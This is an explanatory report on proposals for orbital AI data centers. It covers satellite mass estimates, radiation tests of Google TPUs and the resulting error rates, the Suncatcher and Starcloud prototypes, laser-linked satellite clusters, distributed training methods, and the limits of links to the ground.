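Turyshev calculates that each kilowatt of computing requires 16.9 kg of solar panels and 12.5 kg of radiators. The structure, thrusters, communications, shielding and packaging around the chips add 5 to 30 kg, for a total of 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt. For a cluster of twenty 100 kW satellites and four others that communicate with the ground, he calculates 49 kg per kilowatt.

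Musk's figure is much lower, at 10 kg per kilowatt, based on the 100 kW of computing power per ton that van Berkel quotes. This is a target, and SpaceX's first design, AI1, is supposed to achieve only 70 kW per ton, or about 14 kg per kilowatt.

The panels explain much of the gap. Turyshev assumes that they produce 100 watts per kilogram, within the range of 30 to 165 he takes from a survey of spacecraft. At that rate, even without any losses, the panels would use up Musk's entire 10 kg and leave nothing for chips or radiators. AI1 has 1.25 kW of panels for each average kilowatt of computing, which would weigh 12.5 kg and leave less than 2 kg for the rest of the satellite. Both of SpaceX's figures therefore require much lighter panels than Turyshev assumes. That is plausible for a company that builds thousands of satellites, but the published figures don't include a mass breakdown that would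 let outsiders check it.

Google's estimate for the Starlink v2 mini works out to roughly 20 kg per kilowatt, based on a mass of 575 kg and panels that produce about 28 kW. This counts the power of new panels in full sunlight, not the power that reaches a computer. If each kilowatt of computing needs 1.69 kW of panels, as in Turyshev's calculation, the figure rises to about 35 kg, at the bottom of his range. The comparison is still rough, because an internet satellite carries large antennas that a data center satellite could leave out, and lacks the racks of chips that a data center satellite would need.

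Radiator estimates also have similar areas but very different weights. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) proposes small computers strung along a long cable, each with a 2 by 3 m radiator made of thin aluminum tubes and graphite fins. Each radiator sheds 2 kW and weighs about 5 kg. Per kilowatt, that is 3 square meters of panel and 2.5 kg, compared with Turyshev's 2.5 square meters of emitting surface and 12.5 kg. The tether design is preliminary. Its radiator weighs less than 1 kg per square meter, while Turyshev's range for complete systems with puncture protection starts at 2 kg per square meter.

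### One sheet for panel, chips and radiator

In April 2026, Gaalema and colleagues at the University of Austin proposed saving weight by combining solar cells, chips and a vapor chamber in each panel of a satellite. Their satellite is a long sheet of 16,600 panels, each 1.7 m square and supplying 1 kW to its own chips. Solar cells cover the side that faces the Sun. Behind them are a 4 mm gap, which keeps most of their heat from the other layers, then the chips, and then the vapor chamber, which forms the back of the panel.

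A vapor chamber is a flat version of a heat pipe. Water evaporates where it touches the hot chips, the vapor spreads through the chamber and condenses on the cooler parts, and a wick draws the water back. This spreads the heat over the whole back of the panel without pumps. The radiator can stay cool because it is as large as the solar panel. Each square meter has to emit about 460 watts: 367 from the chips, 80 that leak through from the solar cells and 12 from the Earth. It can do this at 35°C. The chips run at about 41°C, which avoids most of the extra energy use of hot chips.

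The weight saving comes mainly from using the radiator as the frame for the solar cells. The sheet weighs 3.15 kg per square meter, of which the radiator accounts for 2.40, the solar cells 0.52 and the computers 0.23. The newest panels on the International Space Station weigh about 6 kg per square meter and only generate electricity. A complete satellite would weigh about 150 tons and supply 16 MW. That is 112 kW per ton, or 9 kg per kilowatt, slightly better than Musk's figure. The satellite would fly rolled up in a single Starship, and argon gas would inflate tubes along its edges to unroll it to a length of 2.2 km.

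Almost none of this exists yet. The design needs custom chips, custom radiators and thin solar cells made of silicon and perovskite, a newer light-absorbing material. The authors write that the cells and chips still have to pass radiation tests. They have not simulated the cooling in three dimensions or analyzed the twisting of the long, flexible sheet, which they call the most important structural risk. The panels have hardly any reserve for aging. Each produces about 1,050 watts when new, and if it lost 15%, as in Turyshev's calculation, the satellite would have a mass of about 10.5 kg per kilowatt by the end of its life. Punctures should do limited damage because each panel has its own sealed chamber.

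Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also expect satellites to eventually combine computing, power and radiator, much as smartphone makers moved many separate parts onto one chip, but they plan to use conventional separate parts for now. The idea is more credible as a direction for development because two independent groups have reached it, but their agreement does not make the 9 kg figure more credible.

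### Where weight decides

Turyshev's formulas set no maximum on total computing, and an operator can add more by launching more satellites of the same kind. The constraint is how much mass that takes and what each kilogram costs to build and launch. *The Physics Wall Facing Orbital AI Data Centers* (Tomaswick, 2026), an article about Turyshev's work, goes further than the calculations when it describes the physical constraints as prohibitive.

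Musk's plan is to launch a million tons of satellites a year, which would take 5,000 flights of a rocket that carries 200 tons, or about 14 a day. If each satellite lasted five years, the estimates would lead to these fleets:

| Estimate | Mass per kW | Added each year | Share in orbit, with 20 GW on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaalema and colleagues, integrated sheet | 9 kg | 112 GW | 97% |
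| Musk | 10 kg | 100 GW | 96% |
| SpaceX, AI1 | 14 kg | 70 GW | 95% |
| Starlink v2 mini, with Turyshev's losses | 35 kg | 29 GW | 88% |
| Turyshev, cluster of 100 kW satellites | 49 kg | 20 GW | 84% |

At that launch rate, even the heaviest satellites would put a large majority of computing in orbit, so the dispute over mass affects the price more than orbit's share. Adding 100 GW a year would take about 24,500 flights with Turyshev's satellites, compared with 5,000 with Musk's.

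A 99.999% share remains implausible with any of these designs. It would take 4 billion tons of new satellites each year at Musk's figure, and nearly 20 billion at Turyshev's 49 kg. The larger amount is about ten times the weight of the steel the world makes in a year.

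## Tests of AI chips on the ground and in orbit

Chips in orbit are exposed to radiation that the atmosphere and the Earth's magnetic field mostly keep from reaching the ground. The calculations of power and heat don't cover the effects of this radiation, and only experiments can show whether chips designed for ground data centers give correct answers in orbit. The most detailed evidence comes from tests at a particle accelerator in California. A few satellites have also run AI models in orbit, but all of these satellites are tiny compared with data centers.

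### Google's chips in a proton beam

For Project Suncatcher, Google's researchers tested a Trillium TPU, the sixth generation of the chip, and its host, the AMD server that feeds it data, in a proton beam at the University of California, Davis's Crocker Nuclear Laboratory. Protons make up much of the radiation in low orbit. Those in the beam had an energy of 67 million electronvolts (MeV), enough to get through about 18 mm of aluminum. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe the results as the first published for a chip of this kind.

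Radiation can damage a chip gradually or disrupt it instantly. Over years, charge collects in the chip's insulating layers and changes how its transistors behave. Engineers measure this cumulative dose in rads, and one rad is a hundredth of a joule absorbed per kilogram of material. Even on the first day, a single particle can leave a dense trail of charge that flips a bit in the middle of a calculation or crashes the computer.

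The team expects chips in a sun-synchronous low orbit, behind the equivalent of 10 mm of aluminum, to receive about 150 rad a year, or 750 rad over a five-year mission. The beam delivered between 2 and 1,000 rad a minute, so a year's dose took 75 minutes at the lowest rate and nine seconds at the highest.

The chips ran programs while the beam hit them. Some programs wrote patterns into the high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor in the same package, and checked whether the patterns read back correctly. Others mainly tested the arithmetic units or ran a complete transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The team left the heat sinks on so that the chips could run at full power, and aimed the beam from below because the large heat sink on top would have blocked it.

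The memory was the first part affected by the radiation dose, showing irregularities after 2,000 rad, which would take more than 13 years to accumulate at the expected rate. All the other tests still ran correctly at 15,000 rad, the highest dose any single chip received and about a century's worth in orbit. The team saw no permanent failure that it could attribute to the dose.

That is a comfortable margin, but it depends on the shielding, which adds weight. Aluminum 10 mm thick weighs 27 kg per square meter. A 120 kW rack of 0.6 by 1.2 by 2 m has a surface of 8.6 square meters, so covering it would take about 230 kg of aluminum, or 2 kg per kilowatt of computing. That would add about 4% to the 49 kg per kilowatt of Turyshev's satellites, but 20% to Musk's 10 kg. Chips that are spread out are harder to protect. The integrated sheet that Gaalema and colleagues propose weighs only 3.15 kg per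 square meter in total, so its chips would need small shields of their own or would have to tolerate a much higher dose.

### Errors in inference and in training

Single particles caused errors long before the accumulated dose did any damage. The most common error was silent data corruption, a wrong result that the computer does not detect. It occurred about once per 17 rad, though the average varied from 14.4 to 20 rad depending on the workload. Roughly 130 million protons crossed each square centimeter of the chip for every such error, according to the researchers' conversion of dose into particles. At 150 rad a year, each chip would make about nine silent errors a year.

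Errors in the high-bandwidth memory were easier to notice. This memory stores check bits that let it repair small errors and report larger ones it cannot repair. These larger errors stopped the test program and occurred once per 44 rad on average, based on 203 events. The TPU itself crashed only about once per 5,000 rad. The host failed much more often, with one crash or reboot per 450 rad for its processor and one per 400 rad for its memory, or about 0.7 a year in total.

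The table converts these doses into yearly rates, and into the average time between errors for a training run on 100,000 chips.

| Error | Average dose per error | Errors a year at 150 rad | Average interval with 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent data corruption in a TPU | 17 rad | 8.8 | 36 seconds |
| Memory error that the TPU cannot repair | 44 rad | 3.4 | 93 seconds |
| Crash of a TPU | 5,000 rad | 0.03 | 2.9 hours |
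| Crash of a host | 212 rad | 0.7 | 30 minutes, if four TPUs share a host |

Google's researchers think the silent errors are probably acceptable for inference. They calculate that if a chip performs one inference per second, about one in 3 million will go wrong. A bad answer reaches one user and doesn't affect the next request, and many flipped bits would not change the answer.

The figure of one in 3 million applies to short answers. Longer tasks carry more risk, and AI systems increasingly work on tasks that take hours. A task that had eight chips to itself for an hour would have a silent error about once in 124 attempts. The real rate should be lower, because operators usually have each chip work on many requests at once, and an error would often affect only one of them.

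Training is more vulnerable because the chips combine their results. Commonly, each chip calculates how the model's parameters should change based on its own portion of the data. The chips then average these changes, and all begin the next step with the same new parameters. A wrong number from one chip can therefore spread to the other 99,999 in one step and remain in the model. Large runs typically take a few seconds to tens of seconds per step, so an error every 36 seconds would affect a sizable share of the steps.

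The damage depends on which bit flips. TPUs do much of their arithmetic in a 16-bit number format called bfloat16. Flipping the last bit changes a number by less than 1%, which would almost always have a negligible effect on the average. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which could ruin the run if it went undetected.

Software can catch many of the worst errors. It can discard any update that is far larger than usual. It can also add a row of column totals to a matrix before a multiplication and check afterwards that the totals still agree, which takes little extra computation. Performing every step twice and comparing the results would catch nearly all silent errors, but it would halve each satellite's useful computing and double the mass launched per useful kilowatt. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write that the effect of errors on training and the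 value of such protections need further study.

The memory errors may be the harder problem for training. When one stops a chip, operators usually stop the whole run, load the last saved copy of the parameters and continue from there. With an interruption every 93 seconds, the run would make little progress unless saving and reloading took only a few seconds. A better approach would be to let the remaining chips carry on without the affected one. The paper cites research on training methods that need less communication and tolerate faults better, but Google did not try any of them in its test.

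Training in orbit may still be possible, but operators could not run their ground software there unchanged. Moving 99.999% of computing to space would require them to solve this problem for nearly all training.

### What the beam could not reproduce

Google's researchers list cosmic rays as part of the environment they expect in orbit, but their test beam contained only protons. Galactic cosmic rays also include heavier nuclei, such as iron, which leave much denser trails of charge. One of these nuclei can cause a short circuit that burns out the chip unless the power is cut quickly. The protons in the test also differed from those in orbit, because the heat sink and circuit board slowed them by varying amounts before they reached the chip.

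The timing of the radiation also differed between the test and orbit. The 150 rad a year is an average, and a satellite in a near-polar orbit gets much of its dose over the South Atlantic, where the Earth's inner radiation belt comes closest to the ground. Solar storms can add bursts of protons near the poles. Errors would therefore come in bunches, with long quiet periods in between. The 81 satellites in Google's example would fly within about a kilometer of their cluster's center, so they would all pass through the worst regions at almost the same time.

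A test that delivers years of radiation in minutes cannot show slow aging. Chips in orbit also warm up and cool down thousands of times, which strains the joints between materials that expand at different rates. Only one chip received 15,000 rad, so the result provides little evidence of how much chips vary.

These test results may not carry over to newer chips. Smaller transistors have historically made chips less sensitive to radiation, but according to the paper, this trend does not hold beyond the 5-nanometer generation of manufacturing. Companies would have to test each new design.

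Chips also fail for ordinary reasons. On the ground, a technician can replace a broken TPU at little cost. In orbit, the simplest solution is to launch spares. If 5% of the chips failed every year, 77% would still work after five years, so an operator that needed full capacity for all five years would have to launch 29% more chips than it needed. In NPR's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026), Brandon Lucia, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, estimates that being in orbit multiplies the cost and complexity of such upkeep by 10 or perhaps 100, and says there would have to be a big payoff.

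### The Suncatcher prototype

Google launched its first test satellite on 1 October 2026, on a SpaceX Falcon 9 from Vandenberg Space Force Base in California. The shared mission, Transporter-18, carried 130 payloads, according to Wall (2026) in *Watch SpaceX launch Google AI satellite, 129 other payloads to orbit today*. Planet developed the satellite with Google and was responsible for getting it running in orbit.

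The satellite is about the size of a refrigerator and carries four TPUs. It flies in a sun-synchronous orbit, and its solar panels generate up to 1 kW. Google wants it to work for a year. Travis Beals, who leads the project, described it to NPR as "a very minimal test" to make sure the chips can run in space.

The engineers first had to make sure the hardware would survive the launch. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* that a spacecraft experiences up to 10 times the force of gravity during launch, and that individual parts such as the TPUs can experience 50 to 100 times. The team shook the satellite along all three axes at the frequencies of a rocket launch, and also tested it in a thermal vacuum chamber, which simulates the vacuum and temperatures of space.

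Accounts differ on how long the chips can run and what limits them. In its report on the launch, NPR put the limit at 15 minutes at a time and attributed it to heat. Four weeks later, TechCrunch put it at about 20 minutes for one TPU and attributed it to the chip's power demands, in a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Google's First Data Center Satellite Is Online and Writing Poetry* (2026). The Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家) cited both heat and power demands in *太空里也能跑AI？* (2026).

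Both explanations are plausible, and they are closely connected because nearly all the power a TPU uses becomes heat. *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a member of Google's Gemma team wrote that the model ran on stored solar energy. If so, a TPU and its host probably draw more power than the panels can spare, and the battery makes up the difference until it runs low. Meanwhile, the satellite gains heat faster than its radiators can shed it.

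The time limit comes from the design of this small satellite, not from physics. A perfect radiator at 60°C needs only 1.4 square meters of emitting surface to shed 1 kW continuously. But larger radiators would have added weight, and Beals told NPR that the radiators were already among the heaviest parts. In *Behind Project Suncatcher, our moonshot to put AI in space* (Beals, 2026), Google called cooling "a crucial research challenge".

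### The first response from orbit

After about three weeks of checks, engineers sent the satellite its first prompt in the last week of October. They asked Gemma 4, an openly available Google model already on board, for a haiku from the point of view of a TPU orbiting the Earth. The satellite sent down the 12-word poem as it passed over Svalbard, the Norwegian islands where ground stations can reach polar satellites on nearly every orbit. The team later asked for limericks and reports on the state of the satellite's systems.

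On 30 October, Google announced what it called the first AI response from "a data center class TPU in orbit", in *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026). The claim applies only to TPUs, because a startup had already run an earlier version of Gemma on an Nvidia chip in orbit.

The response shows that at least one TPU and its host survived the launch, and that the satellite could power them, run a language model and send its answer to the ground. This is an achievement for hardware that Google designed for air-conditioned buildings. Stanciuc reports that a Google spokesperson told TechCrunch the satellite was working normally.

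A haiku is a poor test of whether the chip computes correctly, because it has no right answer. If a flipped bit changed one word, the change would look like ordinary variation in the model's output. To find silent errors, engineers have to run calculations with known results and check for exact matches. Google planned to begin heat and radiation tests after the first response, and does not appear to have published any chip temperatures, error counts or uptime figures since.

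A year of operation may be too short to measure the rate of silent errors well. If the satellite runs one TPU for 20 minutes of each orbit of about 98 minutes, which may be optimistic, and has the shielding that Google's researchers assumed, the expected number of silent errors is less than two for the year. A count of two would be about as consistent with twice the expected rate as with half of it. The proton beam can measure error rates much more precisely, but the satellite is better suited to finding problems that the beam could not produce, such as damage from heavy nuclei or from repeated heating and cooling.

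The satellite is also extremely small compared with the orbital computing capacity it is supposed to lead to. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest operating AI data center, had about 946 MW of computing equipment. Matching that would take almost a million 1 kW satellites, even if each could use all its power for computing around the clock. If 20 GW of computing stayed on the ground, putting 99.999% of all computing in space would take about 2 trillion such satellites.

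### Starcloud's satellite and China's constellation

Starcloud put a data center chip in orbit almost a year before Google. Its first satellite carried an Nvidia H100, a graphics processor widely used to train and run large AI models. The satellite flew on a shared SpaceX mission in November 2025, according to ISS Tracker's *Planet bets on orbital data centers in partnership with Google*.

The chip on Starcloud's satellite ran Google's Gemma about a month after launch. In December it also used nanoGPT to train a small language model on the works of Shakespeare, according to *谷歌TPU在太空开机！Gemma 4开口第一句竟是首诗* (2026), an article by the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元. Google's satellite has so far only run a model that was already trained, so Starcloud's provides more evidence about training in orbit.

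Starcloud's nanoGPT run is still very weak evidence about training at scale. nanoGPT is a compact program that students and researchers use to learn how language models work. Its standard Shakespeare exercise takes about three minutes on one Nvidia A100, the generation before the H100. If Starcloud ran something similar, and if an H100 makes silent errors at the same rate as a Trillium TPU, the chance of an error during training was about 1 in 20,000. The run would then very likely have succeeded even if radiation made large training runs impossible. It also used only one chip, so it didn't test the main difficulty of training in orbit, which is exchanging results between chips.

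In May 2025, China launched the first 12 satellites of the Three-Body Computing Constellation, a project of the company ADA Space and the research institute Zhejiang Lab. The developers say each satellite can perform up to 744 trillion operations per second, with an onboard AI model of 8 billion parameters and laser links of up to 100 gigabits per second. They plan a constellation of about 2,800 satellites.

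The main purpose of these satellites is to process data collected in space. An imaging satellite collects far more data than it can send down during its short passes over ground stations, so it helps to analyze the images on board and send only the results. That could become a large business even if computing always costs more in orbit than on the ground, because the alternative is to lose data or wait for it. For the same reason, success at this work is weak evidence for Page's reported prediction. Most computing today uses data that people and machines produce on Earth, and that computing would have to move to orbit for the prediction to come true.

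The projects have published quite different kinds of results:

| Project | Launch | AI hardware | What it has done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starcloud | November 2025 | One Nvidia H100 | Ran Gemma and trained a small language model |
| Three-Body Computing Constellation | May 2025 | 12 satellites, each with up to 744 trillion operations per second | Designed to analyze data on board and share it by laser |
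| Suncatcher prototype | October 2026 | Four TPUs, one running at a time, on up to 1 kW | Ran Gemma 4 and reported on its own systems |

Comparing the rows by operations per second can be misleading, because AI chips perform more operations when they use less precise numbers, and developers often quote the highest figure. Power would be a fairer measure, but a satellite can generate much more power than its chips can use continuously, as Google's prototype shows.

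Commercial electronics had been used in space before any of these satellites. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite Ingenuity, the small NASA helicopter that flew on Mars, as a spacecraft that used ordinary commercial parts. They caution that AI chips are a new case because they are large, perform far more calculations and use the most advanced manufacturing. Particles are more likely to hit a large chip, and a flipped bit is more likely to affect a result when a chip performs more calculations.

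### The pair of satellites due in 2027

Google originally announced a mission of two prototype satellites by early 2027. It launched one earlier, in October 2026, but a single satellite cannot test the connection between satellites that the Suncatcher design depends on. If the TPUs on this first satellite perform well, Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027.

The new satellites will have more power and will communicate by laser. De Selding's *Dazzled by the vision of 1000s of satellites for orbital data centers* describes them as small demonstration craft based on Planet's Owl platform, with extended solar arrays. Planet is developing the same platform for its own Earth-imaging satellites, which should reduce development costs and give engineers more flights to learn from. A Korean report, *구글 첫 우주데이터센터 AI가 보낸 시 한편…"아래로는 푸른 구슬* (문, 2026), says the pair will also carry high-performance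 TPUs.

The most important test will divide one machine learning task between the two satellites. Satellite Today's *Google Targets In-Space Computing With 'Project Suncatcher' Moonshot* (2025) reports that Google wants to validate laser links for such distributed work. For the first time, chips on separate Suncatcher satellites would have to exchange partial results while both were moving, and engineers could measure how often the link dropped out and how long the chips waited.

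A test with two satellites would leave much of the formation problem untested. A cluster of 81 satellites has 3,240 pairs that could collide, instead of just one. Linking two satellites by laser also wouldn't test how to route data through a cluster when one satellite fails. NPR reports that Google eventually wants dozens of TPUs on each satellite, which would require far larger panels and radiators than the first prototype's.

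The two satellites could provide much better evidence on radiation if they have enough power and cooling to run without long breaks. If each carried four TPUs and all eight chips ran continuously for a year, the chips would make about 70 silent errors at the rate found in the beam test, enough to measure the true rate to within about 12%.

Other companies are planning their own tests. According to ISS Tracker, Aetherflux, which began as a developer of space-based solar power, announced in December 2025 that it would start launching orbital data center nodes in 2027 under the name "Galactic Brain".

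## Models of which AI work could run in orbit

A large training run in orbit would need thousands of laser links, and the two satellites that Google plans to launch in 2027 will test one. Nobody has built such a network in space, so the evidence on which jobs could run there comes mostly from calculations of how much data the chips exchange with one another and with the ground.

Copies of a model that train on different data have to combine their changes after every step, in an exchange called an all-reduce. For a model with a trillion parameters, van Berkel counts 12 bytes per parameter, or 12 terabytes per step. Even on the ground, communication accounts for 20% to 50% of the time needed to train GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, according to a performance model he cites.

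Inference needs no such exchange. Van Berkel estimates that a handful of racks could run eight copies of a trillion-parameter model, processing 64 requests together. He considers it a reasonable goal to fit this work into single satellites, each with about the power of one rack. Nearly all the data would then stay on the satellite's internal connections, and speed would depend on the chips' memory, as it does on the ground.

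### Short laser links and tight formations

Google's tight formation would let satellites use ordinary data-center optical equipment, which is fast but needs a lot of light. In the design by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, one link carries 24 colors of laser light at 400 gigabits per second (Gbps) each, for a total close to the target of 10 terabits per second (Tbps). The receiver needs about 240 microwatts. Over 5,000 km, a 5-watt beam from a 10 cm telescope spreads to a radius of at least 95 m, and a receiving telescope of the same size catches at most 1.6 microwatts, too little for this receiver.

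Received power falls with the square of the distance, so the beam would deliver 240 microwatts at about 400 km. The researchers put the limit for all 24 colors at about 300 km. Neighboring satellites don't need to fly 100 to 200 m apart just to receive enough power, but flying that close reduces delay and leaves room for parallel beams. At 320 m, 16 small telescopes could share the same 10 cm opening and together carry about 150 Tbps.

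So far the team has sent 800 Gbps each way, about a twelfth of the target, across a short path on a laboratory bench. In orbit, both ends of the link would be moving. For a 5 km link, the telescope has to point to within about a microradian, which is 5 mm at the far end. According to the paper, commercial satellite terminals already achieve this accuracy.

The satellites fly unconnected on separate orbits with the same period, so in perfectly regular gravity the cluster would return to its original shape after each orbit without using fuel. The Earth's bulge disturbs this pattern. Google's researchers calculate that slightly changing the cluster's proportions would reduce the resulting drift to under 3 meters per second a year for each kilometer from the center, which takes little fuel to correct. But the control system has to be very reliable, since a satellite drifting at 1 cm per second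 would cover the 100 m to its neighbor in less than three hours.

*Designing Dense Satellite Clusters for Distributed Space-based Datacenters* (Pénot and Balakrishnan, 2026) describes a cluster tilted by 60° so that it turns like a solid disc, with each satellite at a fixed distance from the center and from its neighbors. With the same radius and minimum spacing as Google's example, it holds 367 satellites instead of 81.

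Large satellites would lose much of this advantage. Satellites begin to shade one another when they extend more than 19 m from their centers. SpaceX's design spans over 75 m, so it extends about twice that far. Satellites of that size would need to be about 200 m apart, so only about 90 would fit.

### Eight thousand satellites against 8,000 racks

In July 2026, van Berkel compared a ground data center of 8,000 racks with 8,000 satellites of similar power. Each system totals roughly 1 GW. His main measure is bisection bandwidth, the amount of data per second that a network can carry when half of its computers send to the other half. It matters for training because each half needs the other half's results at every step.

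Ground data centers use Clos networks, in which layers of switches provide many parallel paths between racks. Van Berkel calculates a bisection bandwidth of 28,800 terabytes per second (TB/s) for such a network. For satellites, he assumes a grid whose opposite edges connect (a torus), with each satellite linked only to its nearest neighbors by 100 Gbps lasers like Starlink's. A flat grid would provide 2.25 TB/s and a cubic one 10 TB/s. Data would take 600 to 1,800 microseconds to cross these satellite networks, compared with 4 microseconds on the ground.

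Training would slow down by less than the difference in bandwidth, because the ground network has capacity to spare. Van Berkel estimates that the computers perform about 500,000 calculations for every byte that crosses the middle of the network. At that ratio, the satellite networks could support between 1.1 × 10¹⁸ and 5 × 10¹⁸ calculations per second, while the ground data center achieves about 2 × 10²¹. Training in orbit would therefore take 400 to 1,800 times as long, which van Berkel reports as two to three orders of magnitude. He concludes that competitive training of the largest models in orbit is not credible within two to three years, and that even ten years looks optimistic.

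He also calls his model "crude", and the result depends heavily on the links and the layout. He mentions that satellites could also form a Clos network. Pénot and Balakrishnan had already worked out how to do this by using some satellites as switches. For clusters of up to 2 km in radius, they found arrangements that keep every laser path clear throughout the orbit. By their formulas, 8,000 computing satellites would need 2,000 more satellites as switches if each switch had 40 laser links. With 12 links per switch, the most they tested, the network would need three switches for every two computing satellites.

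Applying van Berkel's method to faster links and to a Clos layout gives much smaller slowdowns:

| Network | Speed of each link | Bisection bandwidth | Training time compared with the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat grid | 100 Gbps | 2.25 TB/s | 1,800 times |
| Cube | 100 Gbps | 10 TB/s | 400 times |
| Flat grid | 10 Tbps | 225 TB/s | 18 times |
| Cube | 10 Tbps | 1,000 TB/s | 4 times |
| Clos, with 2,000 switch satellites | 800 Gbps | 800 TB/s | 5 times |
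| Clos, with 2,000 switch satellites | 10 Tbps | 10,000 TB/s | About the same |

Bandwidth would therefore no longer be the obstacle if Google's target links worked in a large Clos formation. That would be difficult, since each switch satellite would have to handle 400 Tbps. The table also leaves out delays and broken links. Van Berkel adds that the usual all-reduce methods send data across the middle of a torus several times, which would make the grid and the cube even slower.

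His ratio of 500,000 calculations per byte is also questionable. It assumes that the model processes a million tokens between exchanges, which is only 125 per rack. Meta processed up to 16 million between exchanges for the largest Llama 3 model in 2024, which would reduce the slowdowns by up to a factor of 16. Many newer models have a lower ratio because they use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many smaller networks. The chips do less calculation but still exchange changes to all the parameters. If a model used a sixteenth of its parameters for each token, this would cancel out the benefit of processing 16 million tokens between exchanges.

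### Training with fewer exchanges

Google researchers published an alternative to the all-reduce three months before the paper in which Van Berkel sees no obvious one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) divides the chips into groups called learners. Each learner trains its own copy of the model and regularly sends part of it to a central program, which combines the parts from whichever learners have sent theirs and sends back the result. The learners keep working during the exchange, so a failure in one doesn't stop the others.

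Models of up to 9 billion parameters trained with eight learners performed as well as conventionally trained ones. The team also simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. With eight learners, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional system that can keep running on fewer chips when some fail. At the rates in Google's beam test, radiation would interrupt each chip about four times a year, so 300,000 chips in orbit would have about as many interruptions in total as the simulated 1.2 million.

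Google DeepMind (2026) reports using the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four U.S. regions over connections of 2 to 5 Gbps. A single Starlink laser carries at least 20 times as much. This seriously weakens the argument that satellite networks are too slow for training. Each tight cluster of satellites could act as one learner, and ordinary lasers could connect the clusters.

The chips inside a learner would still have to exchange data at every step, so Google's short links would still be needed, but among hundreds of satellites at a time instead of thousands. A trillion-parameter model is also about 80 times larger than the one DeepMind trained. Douillard and colleagues found that their method performs better relative to conventional training as models grow, but they did not test it near that size.

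*AI Infrastructure in Space* is more pessimistic. It argues that training and inference software assumes a network that is always on and loses no data, which links between satellites cannot provide because they are intermittent. This objection is sound for satellites in different orbits but weaker for a cluster like Pénot and Balakrishnan's, whose satellites always stay in view of each other.

### Inference on more than one satellite

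Operators on the ground often split inference between machines to use their chips more efficiently. In *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space*, Troch, Sanchez-Vital and colleagues (2026) calculated how far apart satellites could be and still split inference this way.

One method uses one machine to read the prompt and another to write the answer. The first machine sends the second its stored intermediate results, about 12.6 gigabytes for a prompt of 32,000 tokens. Because this happens only once per request, moving the satellites from 300 m to 1,000 km apart adds just 3.3 milliseconds. Link speed matters much more than distance. The transfer takes up 24% to 31% of the wait for the first token at 100 Gbps, but only 4% to 6% at 800 Gbps. Troch and colleagues caution that 800 Gbps may be unrealistic over long distances. But by Google's link calculation, a 10 cm telescope 1,000 km away would receive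 enough light for about 1,600 Gbps.

The other method splits the model, putting the attention parts, which relate tokens to one another, on one machine and the experts on another. The two machines exchange small amounts of data in every layer for every token. In a model with 94 layers, signals between satellites 100 km apart would spend 63 milliseconds per token in transit, which would limit each user to 16 tokens per second. The satellites would have to be within 1 to 3 km of each other to write 100 tokens per second with little time lost in transit.

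These results support van Berkel's optimism about inference and extend it to models too large for one satellite. They cover only communication, under ideal conditions without congestion or lost data.

### Data to and from the ground

However good its internal network, an orbital data center has to receive its inputs and deliver its results. Turyshev describes this need with a ratio he calls communication intensity:

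Γ = data sent between space and ground / energy used by the computers.

He measures Γ in bits per joule. A job with a low Γ does a lot of computing for each bit it sends or receives, which makes it well suited to orbit.

The link to the ground sets an upper limit on Γ. Turyshev starts with a laser with a peak rate of 200 Gbps, which NASA demonstrated from low orbit in 2023. He assumes that a ground station is in view 20% of the time, that at least one of four stations has a clear sky 94% of the time, and that signal fades and other losses leave 70% of the capacity. The average rate is then 26 Gbps. For a 100 kW satellite that is busy 80% of the time, the limit is about 330,000 bits per joule, or 148 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour. A 10 MW station with the same link could exchange only 1.5 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour.

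Text needs far less than this. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that a language model uses 0.213 joules per token. At about four bytes of text per token, its output is 150 bits per joule, less than a two-thousandth of the limit for a 100 kW satellite. A server that uses 500 watts to send out stored video at 10 Gbps would reach 60 times the limit.

*Toward Communication-Efficient Space Data Centers* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a critical bottleneck between the petabits that move inside ground data centers and the gigabits that links to orbit can carry. It proposes sending compact representations that keep only what the task needs. That could help with images and video, but the comparison overstates the problem for language models, whose internal traffic mostly stays inside the data center.

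Text for training could also be sent to orbit fairly quickly. Fifteen trillion tokens take up about 60 terabytes, which a 26 Gbps link could upload in five hours if its uplink were as fast as its downlink. Ten petabytes of video would take 35 days at the same rate. Turyshev warns that the initial upload could decide whether a training job is practical. This is more plausible for video than for text.

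His figures for the link are optimistic. He gets 94% by assuming that cloud cover at the four stations is uncorrelated. With a moderate correlation of 0.3, his formula gives 77%. He also assumes that a station is always free. If a million satellites each used their links fully whenever a station was in view, the ground would need 200,000 laser connections at once. Satellites that handle only text could share far fewer connections, and they could pass data to other satellites that have clear skies below.

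Troch and colleagues calculate a round-trip delay of about 5 milliseconds for a user directly below a dawn-dusk orbit, and about 80 milliseconds, using relay satellites, for a user 10,000 km to the side of it. Near the equator, the longer delay occurs around noon and midnight. A relay in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, would add about 520 milliseconds wherever the user is. These figures exclude time spent on processing and in queues.

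A person chatting with a model would hardly notice an 80-millisecond delay, because it affects only the start of the answer. The delay may matter more for AI agents, which often use tools on the ground and wait for each result. A hundred calls in a row would add 8 seconds, which is negligible in a task that takes an hour but annoying in one that should take 10 seconds.

### Which computing could move

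Turyshev distinguishes three classes of orbital computing. Space-native processing analyzes data that satellites collect and reduces traffic by sending down only the results. Communications-integrated computing adds processors to satellites that already relay data, so the communications business pays for part of the hardware. General computing for users on Earth has neither advantage and must compete directly with ground data centers. Turyshev considers the first two credible early uses, while Page's reported prediction depends almost entirely on the third.

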